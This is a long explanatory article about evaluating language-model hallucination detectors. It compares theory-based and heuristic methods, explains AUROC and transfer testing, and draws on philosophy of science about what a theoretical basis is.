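# Do theory-based detectors of language-model hallucination outperform heuristic ones, and what counts as a theoretical basis?

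## What is a hallucination detector, and how is it scored?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call an answer, or part of one, a hallucination when it is false or when the source supplied with the question does not support it. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that is meant to be higher when the answer is hallucinated. Software can then withhold high-scoring answers or pass them to a person to check.

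Theory-based detectors use a score that their designers derive or motivate from probability, learning theory or an account of the model's inner workings. Designers choose heuristic detectors because they work on examples, and offer no derivation of why they should work. Researchers disagree about whether theory-based detectors work better, partly because they differ on what counts as a hallucination and how to measure success.

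### Kinds of hallucination

A hallucination can be an answer that is false about the world or one that is unfaithful to a source. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives examples of both. In the first, a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. In the second, a model receives a sentence about plastic pollution harming marine life and ocean ecosystems, and when the user asks what harm plastic does, it answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities. That may well be true, but the sentence does not support it. A detector that flags the recycling answer is therefore right under the second definition and possibly wrong under the first, so a result means little unless we know which definition the experimenters used.

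*A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, April 2026) sorted 50 studies and found that 37 concerned factual errors, 12 concerned faithfulness and one concerned both. The review excluded methods that need a source document, so these counts are weak evidence of how common faithfulness work is overall.

Errors also differ in whether they recur when the model is asked the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In its example, a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a wrong one, even with the same instructions. A misconception learned from training data recurs every time.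 A detector that looks for disagreement among repeated answers can find confabulations but will miss these misconceptions.

### What a detector has to work with

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and appends it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens already written:

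$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates why these numbers might indicate whether a statement is true. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many texts about Messi should put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many professions, in which case the token it generates is close to a guess.

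A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, and at 1.0 it draws one at random according to the model's own probabilities. If the same question is sampled ten times at temperature 1.0, the answers may differ.

The model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for that token, called the hidden state. OPT-6.7b, an older open model from Facebook, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

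Detectors differ in how much access to the model they need. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses the three customary names. Black-box detectors need only the text of one or more answers. Gray-box detectors also need token probabilities. White-box detectors need hidden states or other internal quantities, so they usually work only on models with open weights. In the review by Bestetti and colleagues, 34 of the 50 methods used text alone and 16 used probabilities or internals. The reviewers attribute the imbalance to companies selling access to their most capable models without exposing what happens inside them.

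A detector's theoretical basis doesn't determine how much access to the model it needs. A detector with an elaborate derivation may need only text, while a classifier with no derivation may need every hidden state in the model.

### Five heuristic detectors

A theory-based method should have to beat the five detectors below. Each is simple enough to implement from a short description.

**Average token probability.** Take the logarithm of each token's probability, average over the answer and change the sign:

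$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Raising $e$ to this number gives the perplexity. The two rank answers identically, so papers call either one perplexity. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average negative log-probability is about 0.88 and the perplexity about 2.4. Twenty more tokens at 0.9 would lower the average to about 0.21, although the third token's probability would still be 0.1. Manakul and colleagues therefore also try the maximum, which depends only on the least probable token.

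Probabilities are an imperfect signal of hallucination because they also reflect wording. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, found that OPT-6.7b gave the sentence "The Earth is flat" nearly 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates". Averaging over tokens removes much of the effect of length, but common phrases still score as safer than rare ones.

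**Answer length.** This detector counts the tokens in an answer. With several sampled answers, it can use the mean or standard deviation of their lengths. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports both as detectors, using ten samples per question at temperature 1.0. The calculation ignores whether the answers are true, and one needs data to learn whether long or short answers are more likely to be hallucinated.

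**Agreement between samples.** SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, is based on the idea that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while details it invents will vary between samples. It generates a main answer at temperature zero, then samples 20 more at temperature 1.0. The simplest of its five versions asks a language model whether each sample supports a given sentence of the main answer, yes or no. "Yes" counts 0, "no" counts 1 and anything else counts 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. With 14 noes, 5 yeses and one unusable reply, the score is 0.725. Another version replaces the question with a classifier that estimates the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence. The version that prompts a language model needs a capable judge, and the weaker models that Manakul and colleagues tried could not do the task.

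**Asking the model.** In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The detector reads the probability the model assigns to the token for "True", called P(True), and uses one minus this probability as the hallucination score. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50%. Showing the model five sampled answers alongside the one it was judging helped considerably on short answers and less on long ones.

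A **probe** is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights using answers already labelled as correct or hallucinated. Farquhar and colleagues use a probe of this kind as a baseline.

The best-known probe, SAPLMA, is a small nonlinear network. Azaria and Mitchell put three layers of artificial neurons, of 256, 128 and 64 units, between the hidden state and the output. They trained it on short true and false sentences about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, using the hidden state at the end of each sentence. Performance depends on which of the language model's layers supplies the hidden state. Of the five they tried, the 20th did best on those sentences for OPT-6.7b and the 16th for Llama 2, a newer model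 of similar size. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses SAPLMA, choosing the layer that scores best on labelled examples set aside for the purpose.

### AUROC

Nearly all the comparisons between detectors use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0.

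Take four answers. The two hallucinated ones score 0.9 and 0.4, and the two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The answer at 0.9 beats both correct answers. The answer at 0.4 beats the one at 0.1 and loses to the one at 0.6. Three pairs out of four are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. (A tie would count as half.)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all four scores by a hundred would leave it at 0.75, so it can be used to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, such as perplexities, probabilities and token counts. But AUROC is also, as Kadavath and colleagues put it, "indifferent to calibration", so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of error, or any other particular chance.

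### Why a good ranking does not supply a threshold

A working system needs a threshold for flagging answers, and AUROC does not determine what it should be. With the four answers above, flagging scores over 0.5 catches one hallucination and raises one false alarm, while flagging scores over 0.3 catches both hallucinations and still raises only one false alarm. The ranking, and therefore the AUROC, is the same at both thresholds.

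The share of flags that are right also depends on how often hallucinations occur. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones. If half of all answers are hallucinated, four in five flags are right. If one in twenty answers is hallucinated, only about one in six flags is right, though the AUROC can be the same in both cases.

SAPLMA's results illustrate the gap between AUROC and accuracy at a fixed cut-off. Azaria and Mitchell tested how well it could tell true from false among 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7b. Using activations from the 28th layer, it had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% at the default cut-off of 0.5, because it labelled too many statements true. They then used 30% of the statements to choose a better cut-off, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

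A threshold chosen on one kind of question can also fail on another. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for 19 detectors to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the gap between that target and the share actually caught. They tested Llama-3-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The average gap for P(True) was 3.5 percentage points when the threshold was set on other TriviaQA questions, and 25.5 points when it was set on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gaps for average token probability were 3.0 and 10.3 points. Neither detector needs labels to compute its score, but choosing a threshold for either one requires labels from data similar to the data in use.

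### Held-out tests and transfer

Experimenters normally fit a detector on some examples and test it on others that they held out. Good results on the held-out examples show that the detector has not merely memorised its training examples, but it may still fail elsewhere, because the held-out questions come from the same collection, with the same format and typical mistakes. Transfer is a detector's performance on a different dataset or task from the one used to train or tune it.

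Kadavath and colleagues ran both tests on a classifier that is related to P(True) but predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They trained one copy on TriviaQA only and another on the first four tasks in the table. The numbers are AUROCs.

| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
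| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The held-out result for the first copy is 0.864, and the four figures beneath it are transfer results. Comparing figures within that column can give a misleading picture of the loss from transfer, because the classifier did better on arithmetic than on the trivia it trained on, presumably because failures in arithmetic are easier to predict. Comparing the two copies on the same task shows a loss of 0.06 for arithmetic and 0.25 for story completion, where the first copy was not far above chance. Neither copy trained on GSM8K, so both figures in that row measure transfer, and the copy with wider training scored higher.

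Tests of transfer also vary in difficulty. Azaria and Mitchell always tested SAPLMA on a topic absent from its training data, which is stricter than an ordinary held-out test. Using the 20th layer of OPT-6.7b, it averaged 71% accuracy. But for five of the six topics, they had built the sentences from tables of facts using a fixed pattern. On statements the model had written freely, accuracy with the same layer was 60% at the usual cut-off, where guessing would give about 50%.

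### The claim under examination

Proponents of theory-based detectors say that these outperform heuristic ones and, above all, that they keep working on data unlike any used to build them. Farquhar and colleagues describe their methods as "grounded in statistics" and report that semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, generalises to new tasks. They argue that a trained classifier depends on future questions following the patterns in its examples. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *HalluGuard* that existing detectors generalise poorly because they rely on "task-specific heuristics", and they propose a score motivated by a mathematical bound on hallucination risk. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly argues that checking agreement between samples often fails when the false text is fluent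 and coherent.

These arguments confuse having a theory with not needing labelled examples. A probe's failure on a new dataset is evidence about fitting to labels, but not yet evidence for theory, because perplexity, sample agreement and P(True) also need no labelled training set, and none of them came with a derivation of why it should detect falsehood. *The Illusion of Progress* found that even answer length often matched far more complex detectors once better correctness labels replaced a faulty standard measure. Performance on unfamiliar data supports a theory only if its detector beats these simple label-free scores on the same data.

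## What makes a detector theory-based rather than heuristic?

Researchers may call a detector theoretically grounded because they have borrowed vocabulary from another field, defined the quantity they want to measure, derived a score from a theorem, found a mechanism inside the model, or proved a limit on the detector's error rate. These support very different claims, and it is easy to do one of them and make a claim that only another would justify.

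### Borrowed vocabulary

The weakest basis is an analogy. An analogy can explain where an idea came from and suggest experiments, but it does not make the other field's results apply to the detector. For example, results about energy in physics apply to a detector score named "energy" only if the score satisfies the same equations. Lipton and Steinhardt's critique of their own field, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), gives an example of an analogy used well. The paper that introduced dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a neural network, compared it at length to sexual reproduction. It kept the comparison in a section headed "Motivation", where readers would not mistake it for evidence.

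Names can also mislead. Lipton and Steinhardt object to "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meaning implies something nobody has shown, such as "thought vectors" for lists of numbers inside a network. One way to check for this is to replace the borrowed word with a made-up one and see whether any step of the argument stops being convincing, because such a step depended on the word's everyday meaning.

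### A definition of the quantity

A definition commits the researcher to a target. Lipton and Steinhardt describe an influential explanation that lacked such a definition. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a popular training technique, attributed the technique's success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly a change in the distribution of a network's internal values during training. It never specified how to measure the change. Later papers repeated the explanation as well known, although some work suggests that it is wrong.

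Suppose instead that a researcher defines a model's uncertainty about a question as the entropy of its answers, a standard measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible answers. Other people can then check whether the detector measures what it is meant to measure, and where it relies on a proxy, a computable substitute for a quantity in the theory that nobody can measure. For example, nobody can list every answer a model might give, so the detector has to use the entropy of ten sampled answers in place of the entropy of all of them.

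A definition of uncertainty is not enough to give a detector a theory of error. The detector also relies on the premise that models tend to be uncertain when they are wrong, which the definition does not support. For example, when a model repeats the same misconception in every sample, the entropy of its answers is zero, as the definition requires, even though every answer is false.

### A theorem

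A theorem can justify more, provided that the detector computes the quantity the theorem is about. Often it computes a related quantity instead. For instance, Zeng and colleagues motivate HalluGuard with an upper bound on risk that has a data-driven and a reasoning-driven term. But an answer with a higher upper bound doesn't necessarily have a higher risk. If one answer has a risk of 0.1 and a bound of 0.9, and another has a risk of 0.3 and a bound of 0.4, both bounds are valid, but ranking by bound wrongly treats the first answer as riskier.

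Some theorems have even less to do with the method they accompany. Lipton and Steinhardt use "mathiness" for writing that tangles formal and informal claims, and "spurious theorems" for results that lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claims. Their best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. It included a proof that Adam converges on convex (bowl-shaped) problems, although in practice Adam was meant for networks whose training problems are not convex. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. Adam had still performed strongly in experiments, so the theorem cannot explain its success.

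Lipton and Steinhardt include themselves among the offenders. Steinhardt cites one of his papers, in which a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had little relevance to the proposed algorithm. Lipton recalls that when he was a new doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations because they tend to persuade reviewers that a paper is deep.

### A mechanism inside the model

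*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) distinguishes models that explain from models that only summarise data, and from sketches that hide missing details behind "filler terms". By this standard a probe is a data summary, because its weights record which hidden states accompany wrong answers. If a researcher says the probe reads the model's "sense of truth", that phrase is a filler term for whatever produces those hidden states.

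In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich describe experiments that could replace the filler. Their example is a worm that backs away when someone touches its head. Experimenters can disable a neuron, touch the worm and see whether it fails to back away. They can stimulate the neuron without touching the worm and see whether it backs away. They can also touch the worm and record whether the neuron fires as the worm backs away. On this account, positive results in all three experiments are enough to show that the neuron is part of the mechanism.

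For a language model, the touch corresponds to a question the model tends to answer falsely, the neuron to some component of the hidden state, and the reversal to the false answer. Using a probe is equivalent only to recording from the neuron. The researcher also has to suppress the component and see whether the false answers stop, then force it on and see whether the model gives false answers to questions it would otherwise get right.

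Critics have argued that an earlier version of this account is incoherent. As Baumgartner and Casini (2025) summarize it, that version counts a part as a component if intervening on the whole phenomenon changes the part and intervening on the part changes the phenomenon. But the whole consists of its parts, so changing the whole already changes some of them, and the experiment cannot show an effect of one on the other. Craver and colleagues reply that experimenters set only the starting condition, the touch, and then take measurements partway through and at the end, so they never intervene on the whole. This reply fits language models well, because the question comes before the hidden states and the answer comes after them.

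A researcher who has run all three experiments can claim to know part of how the model produces the false answers in the study. The claim is limited to those answers because, as Craver and colleagues point out, every mechanism is a mechanism for some particular behaviour. A component that helps to produce wrong birth dates may have no part in inventing court cases. An experimenter can also miss a real component, because a system with built-in redundancy may keep working when one part stops.

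A detector does not strictly need a mechanism, however. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that blood flow in the brain rises during mental tasks but does not explain how people perform them. Brain scanners still use it to locate activity well. A probe could likewise pick up a dependable side effect of hallucination, but its designer would have no reason to expect the side effect to persist when the questions change.

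### A guarantee on the error rate

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that will catch a set share of hallucinations in similar data. Suppose a detector gives each answer a random score between 0 and 1 and flags every answer above 0.05. In the long run it catches 95% of hallucinations, as promised, but it also flags 95% of correct answers. The guarantee therefore supports a claim about the error rate, under the conditions of the proof, but does not by itself show that the score is related to truth.

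### Four tests of a derivation

One test of whether a detector is theory-based is whether its derivation fixes the formula, including the sign. Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so a researcher who decides after seeing the results whether high or low values indicate hallucination will never report less than 0.5, however bad the theory. Any other choice the theory leaves open, such as which layer to read or whether to average over tokens or take the maximum, can also inflate the AUROC if it is made after seeing the results.

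The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes the philosopher John Worrall's analysis of such choices in physics. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. If other evidence already supports the wave theory, the fringes support that value for the wavelength. They do not support the theory itself, because physicists used them to set a value that the theory leaves open. Similarly, suppose a theory implies only that some layer carries a signal of falsehood, and researchers use labelled data to choose layer 16. Good results at layer 16 on those data are then a reason to use that layer if the theory is right, but not a reason to believe the theory.

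**Do the assumptions hold for the model?** A proof about convex problems does not apply to a network whose training problem is not convex. Every theory simplifies, so one with a false assumption can still be useful, but the researcher should measure how far the model departs from that assumption and work out how this affects the ranking.

To test whether a detector's performance depends on the part that comes from the theory, researchers can replace that part with something that has no theory behind it, keep everything else the same, and tune both versions equally hard. Lipton and Steinhardt describe how badly researchers can misjudge where an improvement comes from. Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of improvements in language modelling that researchers had credited to new network designs, and found that the gains came from better tuning. When the designs were tuned equally well,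 one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

Researchers more often use ablation, in which they delete a component and measure how much performance drops. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend ablation but add that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. For a theory-based detector, replacing a term with another is more informative than deleting it. Deletion may hurt performance simply because the score then uses less information, and almost any other informative term might have worked as well.

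One test of whether a detector is theory-based is whether the theory predicts where the detector will fail. For example, if the idea behind detectors that measure agreement between samples is right, they should be close to chance at telling learned misconceptions from learned facts. Confirming this would strengthen the theory, even though an AUROC near 0.5 would look like a defect in the detector.

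### A derivation for answer length

Answer length is the crudest of the heuristic detectors, and nobody needs a theory to count tokens. But it is easy to supply one. Suppose that an answer makes $n$ separate claims, that each is wrong with probability 0.05 independently of the others, and that annotators label the answer hallucinated if any claim in it is wrong. All $n$ claims are right with probability $0.95^n$, so

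$$P(\text{hallucinated}) = 1 - 0.95^n$$

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the risk that an answer contains at least one error is 5% for one claim, about 40% for ten claims and about 64% for twenty. A detector that only counted claims would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on a dataset where half the answers make one claim and half make ten, although every claim is equally reliable.

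The derivation determines the sign, since it implies that longer answers must be riskier. It also leaves nothing to tune, because replacing 0.05 with 0.01 or 0.2 changes the risks but not their order. Its weakness is that the formula is based on the number of claims, while the detector measures tokens, and repetition or pleasantries can lengthen an answer without adding claims. The derivation also doesn't support the version of the detector that uses the standard deviation of length.

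Its assumptions are much shakier. Errors are often not independent: a model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and dates wrong together. If the claims in each answer were either all right or all wrong, the risk would be 5% at every length, and counting claims would be no better than guessing. A more serious problem is that a model may write more about subjects it knows well. For example, its one-claim answers might concern obscure people and be wrong 30% of the time, while its ten-claim answers concern famous people and each claim is wrong 2% of the time. The long answers would then have a risk of about 18%, but the detector would rank them as riskier than the short ones.

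For the substitution test, the number of claims comes from the theory, and the obvious substitute is the number of tokens. An experimenter could collect answers with the same number of tokens but different numbers of claims. If the number of claims did not help identify the hallucinated answers, length must have predicted hallucination for another reason, which might have been that the labelling method marked long answers down.

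The derivation also predicts that length will fail as a detector if annotators label each claim separately. Every claim then has the same 5% chance of being wrong, however long the answer is, so length should have an AUROC of 0.5.

The heuristic now has a derivation with a definite sign and a risky prediction, but the detector still counts tokens and its measured AUROCs are unchanged. "Theory-based" must therefore describe the argument given for a detector, because the formula can be identical with or without one. This complicates comparisons between the average scores of theory-based and heuristic detectors, since those scores test only the formulas. Theory deserves credit for a detector's performance only if it led researchers to a formula they would not otherwise have tried, or if it correctly predicts when the formula will work.

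### Can a derivation found afterwards count?

One objection to the length derivation is that anyone who writes it down today already knows that length can work well as a detector. Philosophers of science call fitting a theory to known results "accommodation" and contrast it with prediction. Some have held that a theory gets no support from evidence it was built to fit.

That position is too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics. Suppose a teacher calculates the mean of every student's test score and then hypothesizes that the class has this mean. The hypothesis comes from the data, yet the data support it about as strongly as data can, because a false value would not have matched them. John Maynard Keynes went further and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that a hypothesis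 proposed in advance usually has some independent ground, and that this ground, rather than the timing, gives it extra weight. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself.

A derivation is a ground of the kind Keynes had in mind. Its date does not affect whether $1 - 0.95^n$ follows mathematically from the assumptions or whether a given model's errors are in fact independent. A derivation found afterwards can therefore be correct, and it can explain results that puzzled researchers when they first obtained them.

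The date can still be a useful clue. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, or fitting a theory to the noise in the data as well as the pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data, Penny Predictor, who bases a theory on part of it and successfully predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who sees all of it before proposing hers.

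Whether Penny's theory deserves more trust depends on what else one knows. If the two theories are the same, their histories are irrelevant. They are also irrelevant if one can score both theories directly for fit and simplicity. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike information criterion for this:

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and a higher result means better expected predictions. A model with three parameters and a log-probability of −100 gets −103. One with ten parameters and a log-probability of −98 fits better but gets −108. Only when outsiders cannot see the theories, or how the scientists built them, does Penny's success become evidence that she avoided overfitting.

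Published detectors usually fall somewhere between theory-based and heuristic. Their papers give the formula and the settings, such as layer 16, the last token and ten samples, but these do not show how many other combinations the researchers tried. The settings may have been chosen because they scored well on the datasets used. A derivation that forced those choices would remove this worry, as would a successful test on datasets that were not used to make them.

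The Akaike criterion itself is of limited use here. Large neural networks can fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) distinguishes two concepts of overfitting and argues that benign overfitting is puzzling only under the concept that implies simpler models should generalise better. The number of weights in a probe is therefore a poor guide to how well it will transfer. Hitchcock and Sober's main point still holds, because it concerns whether the method guards against overfitting, and testing on separate data also does that.

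Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation has an advantage because data that predate a theory are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. Detector results can be biased even without fraud, since a researcher who has already committed to a formula has a motive to choose datasets, a labelling method and baselines that favour it. Results from before the formula existed cannot have been arranged to support it.

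### Severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo's own criterion is the quality of the test rather than timing: data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. When a method is practically guaranteed to find agreement, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test". Choosing a detector's sign after seeing the results is a clear example, because it guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5.

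Searching through layers is a milder version of the same fault, and the arithmetic of the length derivation shows how quickly the chance of a false positive grows. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers carries any information about hallucination, and each has a 5% chance of looking informative in a small sample. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would look informative is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 81%. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

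A separate test set prevents this only if the researchers keep it separate. Mayo describes a model from Duke University that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would help a cancer patient. According to a student who raised the alarm, its developers had removed over half of the original samples, keeping only those that fitted the model best in cross-validation. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, applied the same methods but kept the training and test sets apart, the predictions were no better than chance. By then, patients had enrolled in trials that relied on the model.

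In Mayo's view, fixing the formula beforehand does not fully solve the problem, because researchers can still report results selectively or interpret them generously. Mayo also treats a low long-run error rate as necessary but not sufficient for a sound inference, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The random detector that catches 95% of hallucinations is an extreme example of why a low error rate is not sufficient.

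Mayo also insists on distinguishing a statistical effect from the hypothesis offered to explain it, which matters most for theory-based detectors. Suppose length has an AUROC of 0.75 on some dataset. This result fits the theory of independent errors, but it fits equally well the theories that models ramble when they do not know the answer and that the labels penalise long answers. Labelling individual claims by hand would help to separate these explanations. If models ramble when they do not know the answer, the claims in long answers should be wrong more often, and length should have an AUROC above 0.5 even on individual claims. It should not if errors are independent and equally likely. Finding a high AUROC for whole answers on twenty more datasets would do much less to decide between these two theories.

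Some critics deny that the severity of a test matters once the results are in. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence for a hypothesis depends only on how probable the hypothesis makes the observed data. On that view, it is irrelevant how many layers a researcher tried or what they would have reported if the data had come out differently. Mayo (2025) replies that this kind of search changes how easily a false claim could have passed, so an assessment of the evidence has to take it into account. Detector researchers can mostly avoid this long-standing statistical dispute by fixing the detector's layer, sign and settings, then running it on new data and reporting whatever results they get.

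## Why would theory help on data the detector has not seen?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that a designer who has no data from a new setting must assume that something stays the same between the old setting and the new one. Proponents of theory-based detectors claim to know what that something is. Their main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hallucination has a cause or constituent, which the theory names.
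2. This cause or constituent is related to error in the same way on every dataset.
3. The detector's score measures it.
4. So the score will rank errors above correct answers on new data.

Detector papers rarely explain why theory would help on unseen data, but several rely on the idea that it does. In *CausalGaze*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that existing classifiers pick up "spurious correlations" and overlook the underlying causal mechanisms. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) explains the transfer of its detector, SpikeScore, by coarse fluctuations in the model's reasoning that do not depend on the subject matter.

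Even if all three premises are true, the ranking may be poor. If the named cause produces a tenth of all errors, and the score identifies those perfectly but is no better than chance on the rest, the AUROC is only 0.55.

### Is there one thing to detect?

Hallucinations on different subjects may share a cause, and the best candidate is ignorance. A model that never learned a fact still has to write something, whether the question is about a cancer drug or a footballer, so the same process could produce errors in both cases. Hidden states also provide some evidence for a common cause. Researchers call a set of weights that separates true from false statements a "truth direction", and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model contains many of these, some fully general, some limited to a single domain, and others in between. If so, a good theory might pick out a general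 one.

One objection is that "hallucination" covers several failures. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that different hallucinations arise in different parts of the process that produces an answer, and that each detector observes only some of those parts. In its tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no family of detectors did best on every benchmark. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) concluded from probes that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms rather than a universal one.

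This objection is strong against a theory of all hallucination but much weaker against a theory of one kind. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends that researchers study narrow, clearly defined kinds of hallucination for this reason. But anyone using a detector for one kind then has to know which kind of error the new data contain.

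### Is the relation to error stable?

Some relations between internal signals and error survive a change of setting. *HACK* (2025) found that probes trained under one way of prompting came within 5% of their usual performance under others, and *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes lost little performance when they read answers written by other models. Both results come from fitted probes, so this stability is not unique to theory-based scores. Transfer across tasks is also harder than transfer across prompts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), directions learned from simple facts carried over to other factual retrieval but weakened on counting and multi-step arithmetic, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar failure between tasks.

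*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) computed the direction from the average hidden state of correct answers to that of hallucinated ones, and found that the directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles. It is unclear why. The datasets might contain different types of hallucination, or the directions might reflect artefacts such as prompt templates and labelling conventions. The paper favours the first explanation because directions were about seven times as similar within a dataset as between datasets. But answers within a dataset usually share a template and a labelling convention too, so this comparison does not settle the matter. If artefacts explain the difference, a theory-based score that ignored them could still transfer to new datasets, but if the types of hallucination differ, a single score may not be enough.

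Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a hallucination and in whether annotators label phrases, claims or whole answers. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, therefore treat a detector's result as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. For example, the answer about plastic and recycling would get opposite labels on a faithfulness benchmark and a factual one, so a detector that classifies it the same way on both would be wrong on one of them.

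Scoring rules matter even when the definition is fixed. Belikova and Rykov took 154 texts in which several people had highlighted the hallucinated words, and scored each person's highlighting against everyone else's. They compared the same highlighting with two references, the words most of the others had marked and the words any of them had marked. Switching from the first reference to the second lowered the average score from 0.288 to 0.071 under a metric that required identical boundaries, but raised it from 0.410 to 0.750 under one that accepted any highlighting inside the reference.

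### Does the score measure the right quantity?

A theory at least lets researchers check how well a detector measures what it is meant to measure. If the theory concerns the entropy of a model's answers to a question, a researcher can estimate it from ten samples and again from a thousand, and see how often the ten-sample estimate ranks questions in the wrong order. Researchers can't run a similar check on a probe whose designer has not said what it measures.

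However, a proxy can work on one dataset and fail on another. Suppose a detector uses disagreement between sampled answers as a proxy for uncertainty about the facts. When the answers are single names, two different names usually mean that the model is unsure. When the answers are paragraphs, one sample may mention a scientist's birthplace and another the scientist's prizes, and a crude measure of disagreement will rise even though the model is equally sure of both. The theory might still be right about uncertainty, but the detector would now be measuring differences in which facts the samples mention.

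### Invariant prediction

The most rigorous case for stable relations comes from research on causal inference. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider data from several environments, such as different experiments or populations. They assume that in every environment $e$

$$Y^e = g(X_S^e, \varepsilon^e)$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $X_S$ is a set of predictors and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that is independent of them. The function $g$ and the distribution of the noise are the same everywhere. The predictors may be common in one environment and rare in another, but once their values are known, the probability of each outcome is the same in both.

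Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear causal models, the direct causes of the outcome have this property. A doctor who predicts skin cancer from its causes, rather than from a symptom that looks different on darker skin, could therefore use the same predictor on a new population.

The proof holds only under demanding conditions. The set must include all the direct causes, since an incomplete set or a set of indirect causes may not be invariant. Whatever makes the environments differ can alter the predictors but must not directly alter the outcome. Hidden variables that influence the outcome can also invalidate the result.

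For a detector, the outcome is the label "hallucinated" and the environments are datasets. Suppose errors have two direct causes, gaps in the model's knowledge and misleading passages in the prompt, and a score measures only the first. Answers with a given score might be wrong 40% of the time on a dataset with no misleading passages and 70% of the time on one with many. A new labelling rule is a more serious problem because it changes how the outcome is produced, and the proof holds only if that stays the same.

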